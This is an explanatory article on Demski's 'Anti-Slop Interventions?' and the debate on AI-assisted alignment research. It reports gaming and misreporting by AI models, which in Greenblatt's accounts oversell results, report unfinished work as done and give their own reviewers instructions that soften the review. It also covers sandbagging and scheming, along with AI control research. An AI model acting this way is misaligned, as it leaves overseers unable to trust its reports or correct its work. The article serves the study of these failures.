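# Abram Demski's "Anti-Slop Interventions?": keeping AI-assisted alignment research from going wrong

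## The post and the danger it starts from

Abram Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* is a short essay about one way AI could mislead the people trying to make it safe. Demski, an AI safety researcher, posted it on 4 February 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where many people in his field publish and argue. He fears that slop, AI output that looks good at first glance but proves wrong or empty on close reading, could persuade people that they have solved the alignment problem when they have not. The alignment problem is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. He suggests that safety researchers work on making AI models less prone to slop, even though such work is dual-use, meaning that it makes AI more capable as well as safer. He put a question mark in the title because the argument felt "conjectural" to him, and he mainly wanted feedback on it.

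"Slop" has a broader meaning in everyday use. Fortune's *The word of the year is slop, Merriam-Webster says* (2025) gives the dictionary's definition as low-quality digital content, usually mass-produced with AI. Demski also starts from that sense, including images with extra fingers, but he worries about a kind of slop that is harder to recognise, a fluent and well-organised technical argument that contains a flaw.

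Demski's background is in agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it takes for a system to reason, pursue goals and trust other reasoners. He wrote *Embedded Agency*, his best-known work, with Scott Garrabrant. He was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, until it closed its agent foundations team in 2024 (*Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, 2024). In his main research programme, he studies when an agent that can modify itself will keep the properties that made it safe, and much of this work consists of proofs. He treats the problem as a question about trust, first an agent's trust in itself and then, as his MATS mentor page, *Abram Demski*, puts it, the conditions under which humans can justifiably trust AI.

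Two things prompted the essay. A colleague had told Demski that almost anything safety researchers publish now could do net harm, because future AI systems will read it and nobody can count on those systems being aligned. Demski disagreed, replying that AI already helps build the next AI: developers use models to train other models, programmers write code with them, and researchers talk problems through with them. He calls this a weak form of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. He expects the process to intensify while humans stay partly involved, until someone, human or AI, makes a mistake that pushes things drastically off course. He thinks the key question about publishing a piece of information is whether it makes such a mistake more or less likely. The other prompt was a post that described one such mistake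 in detail.

### How a false solution could get through

That post was John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research*, published about two weeks earlier, in January 2025. AI control is research on how to use AI safely even if it is scheming, meaning deliberately deceiving people to pursue its own aims. Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks that scheming by the first powerful systems is only a small part of the danger, and he tells a story to illustrate the rest.

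Early transformative AI is the first AI that can greatly speed up AI research; Wentworth pictures it as roughly human-level. Superintelligence is far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Wentworth holds that superintelligence will, by default, kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity unless people first solve some hard technical problems that nobody currently knows how to solve. He examines the hope that early transformative AI will find the solutions in time.

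A lab builds such an AI and notices that it accelerates research, both on alignment and on capabilities (making AI able to do more). The lab's alignment team puts it to work on aligning superintelligence. It returns slop, but the team reads the answer and finds nothing wrong. Engineers would normally try the idea out next, but the full test here would be to build a superintelligence, which could kill them. The team also has little relevant experience, because all its earlier work dealt with weaker systems. So the lab wrongly concludes that it has solved the problem, implements the answer and speeds up the AI's self-improvement. If anyone discovers the error, they discover it too late.

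In this story, the harm comes from a later system that people built on an early AI's advice. Nobody has to lie, and the early AI needs no secret aims. Wentworth observes that many researchers put the chance of catastrophe between 2% and 20% because that is how likely they think it is that an early AI schemes successfully. He finds the range sensible for that one event but thinks most of the risk lies elsewhere.

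Some natural precautions fail in Wentworth's variants of the story. In one, the AI is sycophantic, as present models are, and tends to tell people what they would like to hear. It comes up with clever arguments that the alignment team's favourite idea will work, and the team believes them, but the idea does not work. In another, a researcher asks the AI to criticise its own proposal, or to supply evidence or a proof that the proposal is sound. The AI produces arguments that satisfy the researchers but contain subtle, lethal holes. Wentworth argues that finding an argument that sounds good to a particular group of researchers is much easier than solving the problem, so a system searching for something that will satisfy them is likely to find a persuasive argument well before it finds a solution.

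Wentworth deliberately simplified the picture to two stages. He argues that adding more generations of AI in between does not remove the difficulty, because people would have to get the first system to do sound work on aligning the second, the second to do sound work on aligning the third, and so on up to superintelligence. He also expects AI to produce slop on alignment even while it makes real, checkable discoveries in other fields.

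Wentworth extrapolates all this from how labs and models behave today and offers no measurements for it. His argument depends mainly on the assumptions that no test on weaker systems would expose the error and that a lab would act on an answer it could not test. Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of control research, replied that stopping early AI from escaping or sabotaging research through scheming is valuable enough to deserve a substantial share of safety effort, and that Wentworth had given no convincing reason to put that share below, say, 20%. About eight months later, Wentworth noted that they had identified their disagreement, over how likely early scheming is and how hard it is to fix, but had not debated it. Demski finds Wentworth's view plausible and builds on it, so his essay depends on a question that Wentworth and Shlegeris left open.

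### Proofs that assume their conclusion

Demski adds experience of slop in the kind of work that Wentworth's alignment team would be doing. He had been trying for some time to speed up his research with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024) he reported that they wrote useful code but gave him "garbage" on technical alignment, and that they agreed enthusiastically with whatever he said and summarised his points back to him. By February 2025 he thought they were obviously better but still useful only as a sounding board. When he asked for a solution to a technical problem, the reply would look plausible, but on close analysis one step of the proof would assume the conclusion. This happened often enough that he got into the habit of not reading the replies.

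A toy case shows the fault. Suppose someone asks for a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it, and receives this:

1. Suppose that √2 = p/q, where p and q are whole numbers.
2. Then p = q√2.
3. A nonzero whole number times an irrational number is irrational, so q√2 is irrational.
4. But p is a whole number. This is a contradiction, so √2 is irrational.

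The argument is laid out like a standard proof by contradiction, and the general rule in step 3 is true. But the rule applies to √2 only if √2 is irrational, which is what the proof was supposed to show. With 4 in place of 2 throughout, the same four lines "prove" that √4 is irrational, although √4 is 2.

A sound proof that √2 is irrational has to use something particular to 2. Suppose √2 = p/q in lowest terms. Squaring both sides gives p² = 2q², so p² is even. Then p is even too, and we can write p = 2r for a whole number r. Substituting gives q² = 2r², so q is also even, which contradicts p/q being in lowest terms. The same argument fails for √4, as it should, because √4 is rational.

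Most readers will spot the circular reasoning in the faulty version because they know the theorem and are looking for the trick. In research, the assumed statement is unproven and may be false, and it can be reworded as an intermediate result that looks harmless.

Demski found that errors in newer models' proofs took him longer to catch. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a little while. OpenAI's o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before it answers, seemed better only in that its proofs looked more convincing and he needed more time to find the holes. He had not yet tried its successor, o3, but early reports that it often made things up led him to expect more of the same. Demski calls this "confabulation", meaning the making up of plausible details that one does not know. He prefers the word to the usual "hallucination" partly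 because people who confabulate also tend to defend their story when the evidence goes against it. For him, a more convincing bad proof is worse because it takes longer to reject and is more likely to be accepted. He told a commenter that AI could be useful in his own research, and in any technical branch of AI safety that needs proofs or formal definitions, if it were less liable to confabulate "fake proofs".

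Demski wrote that LLMs help people with little expertise in a subject more than they help experts, and that the level of expertise at which they stop being useful keeps rising. But he thought people were likely to overestimate how fast that level is rising, because they judge by shallow tests, which developers will also naturally optimise for, and because most people are not experts in most fields.

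These are one man's impressions from early 2025, without counts, in a specialised area of mathematics, and AI systems have since become far stronger at mathematics. But independent evidence supports him about the models of that time. For *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues had seven evaluators with olympiad medals or doctoral-level training grade AI solutions to 455 problems from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The evaluators judged 1.9% of o1's solutions fully correct and 94.2% incorrect. The best model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, got 3.8% fully correct. Circular reasoning was among the six recurring fallacies the evaluators identified, although the most common in four of the five models was inventing false facts or theorems. On problems with a definite final answer, o1 gave the right answer 30.8% of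 the time, but only one in eight of those answers came with a fully correct solution.

### The puzzle, and a test for later models

The way the models failed puzzled Demski. He did not expect them to produce correct new proofs reliably, because that is hard, but writing only valid steps should be much easier. He granted that mathematicians skip "obvious" steps, so writing a valid proof takes more than following the rules of logic. Still, most published proofs are written for a fairly broad audience, and a model that can discuss an area's established mathematics fluently should have about the skill it needs to write valid steps. He therefore predicted that a model out of its depth would write a series of valid steps, perhaps with some accidental slips, and fail to reach the conclusion. In the toy case, it would derive p² = 2q², note that p is even, and get no further. A reader could use such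 a partial proof and see where it stops. Instead, Demski got proofs that reached the conclusion by using an invalid step where one was needed. He called these mistakes "strategic" rather than accidental, and wrote that he could think of several explanations but did not know which was correct.

One possible explanation is Mahdavi and colleagues' conjecture that models invent facts because developers train them with rewards for correct final answers. Such training gives no reward for honest but incomplete work, which would produce the pattern Demski saw. Their study did not test this conjecture.

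Later work is evidence against explaining the fault as a simple inability to recognise a bad step. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models write and check proofs in a very simple formal language, so that a program could find the first real error in each. Models often wrote steps that they rejected when shown the same inference on its own, and even the strongest were inconsistent in this way. So, at least in elementary logic, a model can have the knowledge needed to spot an error but fail to apply it while writing. Research mathematics may be different, because bad steps there are harder for anyone to recognise.

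The remaining problem is how to catch such errors once human readers can no longer spot them. A colleague of Demski's predicted that o3-pro, a stronger version of o3, would still produce subtly flawed proofs, but that Demski would now need a team of mathematicians to detect the flaws. Other AI models could not reliably do this checking at the time. Mahdavi and colleagues found that the models they tested almost always failed to distinguish correct solutions from fallacious ones. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of automated grading of university-level proofs, describes AI graders that identify a fatal error but still award generous partial credit.

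Demski disagreed with his colleague, arguing that "a good proof is a verifiable proof". He could ask the model to write the proof in a formal language, so that a program could check that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. If the model could not do this, he could count it as a failure. In the toy case, the program would reject step 3, however convincing the prose sounded, because no earlier line establishes that √2 is irrational.

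The test works only for questions that people can state in mathematics. Demski writes in the same essay that, to his knowledge, the field still lacks a good formal model of what it would mean to solve the hardest parts of AI safety. The team in Wentworth's story would therefore have no theorem to give the checker. If it did have one, the checker could confirm the proof, but people would still have to judge whether a system that satisfies the theorem is safe.

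## Whether an AI can be highly capable and still produce slop

In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski describes the fault behind slop as "a very high preference for convincingness over correctness" when the two conflict, as they do when a model cannot find a correct answer but can still write one that looks correct. Slop in his sense is therefore work that looks better than it is, so an obviously wrong answer doesn't count. A highly capable model can still produce work that looks much better than it is if its ability to convince has grown faster than its accuracy.

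Several other faults are easy to confuse with slop. Suppose a researcher asks an AI to prove a statement, and the AI cannot find a proof:

| What the AI does | What to call it |
|---|---|
| Writes a complete-looking proof with an invalid step where it needed one | Slop |
| Cites a theorem that does not exist | Confabulation |
| Agrees that the researcher's own faulty sketch is a proof | Flattery, or sycophancy |
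| Hides a flaw because a false result serves its own aims | Scheming |
| Gives the steps it can justify and points out the gap | An honest "I don't know" |

A fluent proof that rests on an invented theorem is both confabulation and slop. But the false proof about √2 is slop even though it invents no theorem and flatters nobody. Scheming also requires the AI to have an aim of its own that the deception serves, and Demski says he does not imagine a super-powerful AI hidden inside the sloppy one. He thinks current training methods draw out convincing, flattering and self-justifying answers, though he does not claim to fully understand why.

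An honest "I don't know" doesn't solve the problem any more than slop does, but the researcher learns from it that the problem is still open. Demski acknowledges that his position depends partly on how useful that information is.

### The objection that slop is just weakness

One commenter thought that Demski's model was inconsistent because it treats power and slop as if they could vary independently. In the commenter's view, an AI that produces slop is an AI that does not work very well. Demski had sketched a future in which a model he called "GPT7" persuades people to adopt inadequate safety measures, and humans are extinct a relatively short time later. The commenter argued that an AI that could bring this about would be achieving ambitious goals, so its work could hardly be slop. Wentworth's story has a similar difficulty. If the AI's ideas about safety sound good but do not work, its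 ideas about improving itself should have the same flaw, and the runaway improvement would never start.

The commenter also didn't think it would help to say that the AI has abilities people fail to draw out. Scheming aside, an AI that knows a lot but answers with slop is in effect mediocre.

The commenter offered a simpler account of the danger, arguing that building an aligned superintelligence is harder than building just any superintelligence, partly because trial and error works for the latter. People will therefore be able to build one before they know how to align it. Early AI assistants will probably fail to close this gap in time, and it hardly matters whether they produce slop, admit that they don't know or are misaligned, because somebody will build a superintelligence anyway. The commenter's example was Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who, in the commenter's view, already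 wrongly believes he has solved the alignment problem, without any AI having misled him.

Demski replied that the sloppy AI and the lethal AI in his story are different systems, a couple of development cycles apart. In the story, GPT7 convinces people that some sloppy safety measures are adequate, they keep scaling up, and the resulting superintelligence is a schemer.

Demski argues that a sloppy AI could help to build such a successor because people can quickly test the immediate effects of a proposed improvement, though its long-term effects are harder to check. Most of the AI's ideas may be useless, but quick tests can weed those out with little effort. The dangerous ideas are the ones that appear to work. The AI can also train on the results of quick tests, so its reasoning about immediate effects may contain much less slop than its reasoning about distant ones.

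For example, suppose an AI suggests 1,000 changes to the way a lab trains its next model. A quick test shows that 900 achieve nothing, and the lab discards them. Of the 100 that pass, 90 are sound and 10 have a harmful effect that takes years to appear. The lab adopts all 100. Nine in ten of the AI's suggestions were worthless, but the next model still does better on every test the lab can run. It also has ten faults that nobody knows about. Now suppose the lab trains the AI on these test results until 500 of every 1,000 suggestions pass. If one in ten of those still has a delayed harmful effect, the next 1,000 suggestions will add 50 hidden faults.

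Demski thinks sloppy AI is better described by a division between short-term and long-term effects than by one between capabilities and alignment research. He deliberately avoided saying that it would be good at the former kind of research and bad at the latter. He pointed out that the commenter's scenario, in which a sloppy AI cannot help with self-improvement at all, requires that no easy gains remain from applying existing ideas or from skills that an AI can learn with good feedback. He found this possible but not especially plausible.

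### The cliff beyond the tested cases

To show how a powerful AI could still produce slop, Demski also pictured the tasks people might want an AI to do as a landscape, with easy tasks in the middle and harder ones further out. The region the AI has mastered spreads outwards from the centre. If the AI extrapolates poorly from what it has learned, its performance drops sharply at the edge of this region, and tasks that look much alike can lie on opposite sides. If it extrapolates well, its performance declines gradually. People test the cases that are easy to test, see excellent results and assume that the ability extends further. The AI may make the same assumption about itself if it cannot detect its own blind spots.

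He had watched a small version of this over Discord. A developer was excited about an AI tool that was supposed to build an entire application from a written request, and after trying a few simple examples said it was like magic. Over the next few hours the developer wrote "I'm a little less excited now" and gradually lost most of the enthusiasm. The developer concluded that the tool had seemed magical mainly because its makers had optimised it for the kind of examples people try first.

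Demski extrapolates from hours to months or years. He assumes that future tools, fitted to user feedback, can keep impressing people for days and then weeks even if developers haven't solved the tools' underlying failure to extrapolate. Much of the argument depends on this assumption, and one anecdote about a coding tool is weak evidence for it.

The distinction between quick and slow tests answers the objection about self-improvement, because an AI can be useless at judging long-term consequences and still make its successor stronger. But the distinction does not answer the commenter's simpler account, in which a lab would build superintelligence whatever its own AI advised. In that case, an AI that honestly said "I don't know" would change little. Demski called this a significant point against his position.

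### Mathematics in 2026

Demski's February 2025 complaint about proofs soon became outdated. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians who had dismissed AI models as too error-prone, but who tried them and were soon using them to discover and prove new results. They sometimes did in a day what would once have taken weeks or months.

Much larger results followed on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely an efficient algorithm can approximate the best solution to certain optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that it comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. In November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis,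 a far-reaching statement about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, reports that by early December AIs, or humans with heavy AI help, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months.

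AI has now passed Demski's test of producing proofs that a machine can check, on problems far harder than the ones he was setting.

The Unique Games paper is also nearly the reverse of slop. Aaronson published the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Many citations were irrelevant, and the paper used earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not rule this out. An expert who judged by appearance might well have rejected it. Lean accepted the proof because its check does not depend on whether the writing persuades a human reader.

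The only thing Lean leaves people to check is whether the formal statement is the one they meant, and this can be a small job. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes another October paper, a 199-page one on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition, so a sceptic can read those nine lines instead of the whole paper.

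Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues call a normal rate of repair for frontier mathematics. Four days is a short time to find errors in hundreds of difficult papers, but the record so far is far better than that of o1, whose olympiad solutions graders had judged almost entirely wrong.

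The release is less informative about Demski's original puzzle, which was why a model would fake a step it could not work out. OpenAI had set the model about 4,000 problems, and about 3,600 of them are missing from the release. Readers cannot tell whether the model usually admitted failure on those or wrote false proofs that somebody then filtered out. Only ten of the published proofs come with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Encouragingly, for 27% of the 372 problems, the papers settle special cases and leave the full problem open, which resembles the partial proofs that Demski had originally expected.

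In mathematics, then, more capable AIs were also more often correct, as the commenter who equated slop with weakness would predict. But this result also fits Demski's view, because he had said that a sloppy AI would do well wherever it got good feedback, and mathematics is the field where checking is easiest and most exact. Only work where feedback is poor can distinguish the two views.

### Work that is hard to check

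The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why some alignment research belongs in that category in the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, published in April 2025. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work by a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. In what he calls normal science, they ask looser questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but new experiments and formal methods help settle disagreements. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. His main examples are philosophy and futurism, where disagreements persist.

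Much alignment research is normal science by this standard, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. He worries most about the conceptual part, which includes describing threats that do not exist yet, criticising methods that nobody can test yet and judging whether an overall case for safety holds. A researcher who evaluates a colleague's conceptual work usually has some reason to believe the colleague was trying to get it right. The researcher may not have that evidence about an AI, and so has to scrutinise the work itself more closely. Carlsmith stresses that evaluation can fail in this way even if the AI is not scheming.

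In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described in detail how models behaved on large, difficult tasks. He had mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and found that they oversold their results, played down problems and stopped early while reporting that they had finished. He judged that models were improving faster at making work look good than at doing it well, especially where the work was hard to check, which is almost word for word how Demski defines slop.

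In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to make a program asynchronous, so that one task could pause while others continued, and to make it interruptible at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but never made the program use them. It added no interruptions and ran no tests. The existing tests passed because the code they exercised had not changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it replied that it had not.

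In a similar case, a model wrote questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but left the answer to an intermediate step in the text of the question. It showed Greenblatt a neatly formatted sample without comment, then identified the flaw immediately when he asked if there were any issues. Another model ran a script to set up new machines and reported the job done despite receiving error messages that the script had failed. Greenblatt almost never saw a model volunteer that it was unsure of the quality of its work.

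In these cases the model had the relevant knowledge, or could produce it on request, but left it out of its report. How weak such a model is in practice depends on how closely somebody checks its work. The commenter would call it mediocre in effect, which is right for a user who takes the report at face value, but a user who knows which question to ask gets good work from it.

An obvious precaution is to have a second AI do the checking. Greenblatt found that this helped, often a good deal, but that it failed in recurring ways:

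- Models that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to a softer review.
- Some write-ups persuaded reviewers that a model had achieved something when it had not, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that exact form of cheating.
- Runs that cheated achieved less and looked better, so reviewers' scores could be a poor guide to real progress.

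Demski estimates that he solved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and 50% of another, using prompts and checks he tailored to the particular fault. This took human judgement, and he expects a general-purpose arrangement to do worse.

These are one person's observations, and Greenblatt says his way of working probably makes the faults more common or more visible. He often runs models unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less but was less competent on loosely specified tasks. Both Claude models are now several generations old. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles, on tasks about as demanding for the newer models as his were for these. He thought it would very likely persist on tasks where experts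 disagree and checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.

A later report supports the same conclusion. Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, built a system in which several AI agents work on a research task in parallel while another agent monitors and redirects them. *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (October 2026) explains why Arcadia Impact's own researchers made little use of it. The agents were extremely capable at building and running well-specified experiments but very poor at interpreting the results and deciding what to investigate next, and those decisions take up most of the team's time.

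The team tried to fix this by changing the agents' instructions. At first they told the agents to improve a score, and the agents often cheated to raise it. The team then told them to do good science and to treat the score as an imperfect guide. The agents cheated less often, but they became obsessed with running control experiments on uninteresting questions. They had adopted the habits of careful research but lacked the judgement to tell which questions were worth the effort. Arcadia Impact warns that its findings may not carry over to other systems, and it knows little about how the large labs automate their research.

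These reports are evidence against the idea that AI produces slop only because it lacks capability. By autumn 2026 AI was settling math problems that had been open for decades, while agents at Arcadia Impact could not reliably choose a sensible next experiment. Wentworth had predicted roughly this combination of real discoveries where people can check the work and slop on alignment. The reports do not confirm his further prediction that the slop would fool experts. Greenblatt noticed the bad work, and Arcadia's researchers stopped using a tool that did not help them, though neither report would include slop that nobody noticed.

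Greenblatt now expects a future he calls "Slopolis", in which even highly capable AIs do poor work that looks good wherever work is hard to check. He thinks this is the most likely outcome around the time when AI fully automates AI research, and he distinguishes it from futures in which AIs scheme. He is more hopeful than Wentworth that some people at the labs would notice and that countermeasures would help. Carlsmith is also hopeful because labs could first automate the alignment research that experiments can check, then use that automated research to test and improve methods for judging the conceptual part. He is cautiously optimistic that they could build an AI as good at alignment research as the best humans without first making major conceptual advances.

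### Work that a model does badly on purpose

Slop and scheming are harder to tell apart in practice than by definition. Greenblatt had heard that an earlier Anthropic model sometimes made up bad reasons why safety research would not help, apparently because it disliked the research. He quickly tried once to reproduce this on Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and saw no clear sign of it, so the evidence remains anecdotal.

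Suppose a model went further and, without telling researchers, did worse work than it could have on safety research it disapproved of. As with slop, people would be relying on work that was worse than it appeared. But the cause would be reluctance, not a general habit of favouring appearances, and if the model deliberately hid its reluctance, this would be close to scheming. Carlsmith lists "sandbagging", the intentional withholding of good research, among the things a scheming AI might do. The difference in cause matters for any remedy, since a model could know exactly what it does and does not understand and still hold back effort. With an open refusal, as with an honest "I don't know", the researchers would at least know that the work was not done.

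## The proposed remedy: models with consistent beliefs

Demski wants to change the models themselves so that they no longer produce convincing answers at the expense of correct ones. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* he argues that scaling up current methods will not achieve this, and that researchers need to find out why models fail this way and design ones that don't. He calls the missing quality "coherence". A model is coherent if its statements and beliefs in one context fit with those in others. The word comes partly from probability theory, where beliefs are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, but Demski also uses it informally and illustrates it with four properties.

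### Values, beliefs and reasons

Demski wants a model's values to guide it as reliably in programming and other tasks that don't seem to involve ethics as they do when it answers ethical questions. Suppose a bank asks a model for a program that screens loan applications. The model can explain why a bank shouldn't reject people for their ethnicity, yet its program rejects applicants by postcode, which in that city has almost the same effect. Demski cites jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training, as a sign that models lack this consistency. He adds that a model could resist jailbreaks and still not be fully consistent. This consistency matters for self-improvement because much of the work of building the next AI looks like ordinary programming.

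He also wants a model to apply the knowledge it shows in one context wherever that knowledge is relevant. Suppose a model correctly warns that grapefruit juice can be dangerous with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. A user who takes simvastatin then asks for a week's breakfast plan, and the model includes grapefruit juice. The same fault appeared in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's study, where models wrote proof steps that they rejected when given those steps alone.

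Knowledge does sometimes spread through a model, though not always usefully. In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Demski described how Anthropic had taught Claude some facts about itself, including that it was trained with Constitutional AI, a technique in which a model judges answers against written principles. Claude then kept proposing Constitutional AI as the solution to whatever alignment problem Demski raised. Its arguments were sometimes incoherent, but it had correctly connected the technique with alignment in conversations it hadn't been trained for.

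Demski next requires a model to prefer reasons to rationalisations. It should follow an argument to the conclusion the argument supports, and correct a mistake instead of defending it. Suppose a model would reason its way to C on a multiple-choice question, but when the user adds "I think it's B", it writes an equally fluent chain of reasoning that ends at B. The false proof about √2 had the same fault.

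### Knowing what it does not know

Finally, a model should know the limits of its knowledge and take them into account in each case. Demski thinks the design of current models makes this hard. A language model assigns a single set of probabilities to the text that could come next, and these mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. Suppose someone asks when a minor poet died. The model may give "1871" and "1872" equal probability because it doesn't know the year. It may also give "She died" and "The poet died" equal probability even if it does know the year. It should admit ignorance in the first case and choose a phrase in the second, but the probabilities are the same in both.

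A user can partly tell whether a model knows an answer or is making it up by asking the same question several times. If the model knows the answer, its replies should agree in meaning even when the wording varies, whereas made-up answers should vary in meaning too. In the later essay *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* (2026), Demski notes that this check already works fairly well but cannot catch a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. He suspects that training for people's approval adds to the problem by pushing a model towards a small set of favoured responses. When he asked Claude for story ideas, he kept getting the same five, even after he changed the prompt.

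A test called AA-Omniscience now measures part of this self-knowledge. As Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, explained when it launched the test, a benchmark with no penalty for wrong answers encourages models, and the labs that train them, to attempt every question. The current version has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, on subjects that include law, health, business and software engineering. The firm's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly:

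hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. OpenAI's models guessed far more often. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

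A model can know a great deal and still be bad at recognising what it doesn't know. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model on the early November list. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered about 10%. This implies a hallucination rate of about 69%, since it gave wrong answers to 22 of the 32 percentage points of questions it didn't get right.

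Labs can reduce the rate without making a model less accurate. On an earlier version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found no loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so these figures can't be compared with the November ones.

A low rate doesn't by itself make a model useful, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. The formula also counts every wrong answer as a guess, even if the model repeated an error from its training data and had no sign that it was wrong. And the test covers factual recall, which is quite different from judging whether a research argument is sound. The Claude models that Greenblatt used almost never volunteered doubts about their own work, which is closer to the failure Demski has in mind.

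Demski called the four properties a version of metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy itself works, because he wants AI to take on the best of the human practice of seeking truth. One commenter thought this made them sound grander than they were, since they were basic skills for any good researcher. The commenter said that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, should be familiar with most of these skills but probably couldn't define metaphilosophy. The commenter guessed that people could write benchmarks for the skills and that, with enough money at stake, AI would beat any such test within a year or two.

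AA-Omniscience partly supports the commenter, since it is a benchmark for one of these skills and some models do well on it. But marking such a test requires an answer key, and nobody has one for the conceptual parts of alignment research. A model could also learn to admit ignorance about dates and case law without learning to admit it about conceptual questions in alignment.

### A market in mathematical statements

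Demski turns to logical induction for a formal theory of good reasoning. It fills a gap in ordinary probability theory, whose laws require a reasoner to give probability 1 to every theorem, including those that nobody has proved yet. Real reasoners need sensible degrees of belief about a statement before they find a proof, and a way to improve those beliefs as they learn more.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats such beliefs as prices in an imaginary market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.70 stands for a belief of 70%. Each day a theorem-prover may add to the list of proved statements, and the market sets new prices. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell based on the prices. The market admits every trader that runs efficiently, meaning its daily computing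 time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

Traders can profit from bad prices. If shares in a statement and its negation each cost $0.60, a trader can sell one of each and collect $1.20. Exactly one of the two is true, so the trader pays out $1 and keeps $0.20. Another trader might consider claims that particular distant digits of π are 7s. If the market prices each claim at $0.30 but only one in ten is true, the trader can sell shares in all of them and earn an average of $0.20 a share. If the market never corrected these prices, both traders could keep making money forever.

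Market prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit the market by making unlimited profit at limited risk. At any moment, the statements that the prover has not settled could still turn out in many ways. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses, across all those ways and for all time, stay within some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit.

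Garrabrant and his colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion. They also prove that, for any algorithm that meets it, the price of each statement settles over time and the final prices obey the laws of probability. If an efficient program can write out a series of provable statements, the market learns to price them close to $1, often long before the prover reaches them. The market also learns frequencies, such as the one in ten for digits of π, and its estimates of its own prices become accurate. But these guarantees concern the long run, with no practical limit on how long a particular price takes to become accurate, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

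Demski values logical induction because it gives guarantees about a process of reasoning, which nobody can give for reasoning models such as o1. He considers those models a step in the wrong direction. Persuasion also doesn't help traders in the theory's market, since they profit only by being right. Demski finds it plausible that the theory's ideas could improve language models, but he gives no method for applying them. He also claims that logical induction is a sketch of metaphilosophy, but leaves the defence of that claim for another time. A further difficulty for alignment is that the theorem-prover eventually shows which traders were right, but nothing does the same for a claim such as "this training method will keep a superintelligence safe".

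### Training a model to agree with itself

Demski's later essays come closer to something engineers could try. *Dream, Truth, & Good*, which he posted later in February 2025 and called effectively a follow-up, separates three jobs that developers now train one model to do: predicting text, telling the truth and behaving well. These jobs can conflict. A model that predicts text well must be able to write a convincing lie for a character in a novel, but it shouldn't lie to someone who asks it a question.

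*Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, from January 2026, describes what Demski would research if he worked directly with language models. He starts from the base model, which has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it to be a helpful assistant, which Demski thinks damages an extremely good statistical model. If he asks ChatGPT for plausible news articles from 2030, he can't tell whether he is getting a real extrapolation, science-fiction clichés or something that merely sounds helpful.

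He would therefore label the training texts with facts such as author, date and type of publication, and train the model to answer explicit queries about them. A user could then request a text labeled "news article" and "2030". Demski admits that the model might still draw on science fiction, because it would have seen no real article from 2030, but he thinks users would be more likely to get what they asked for.

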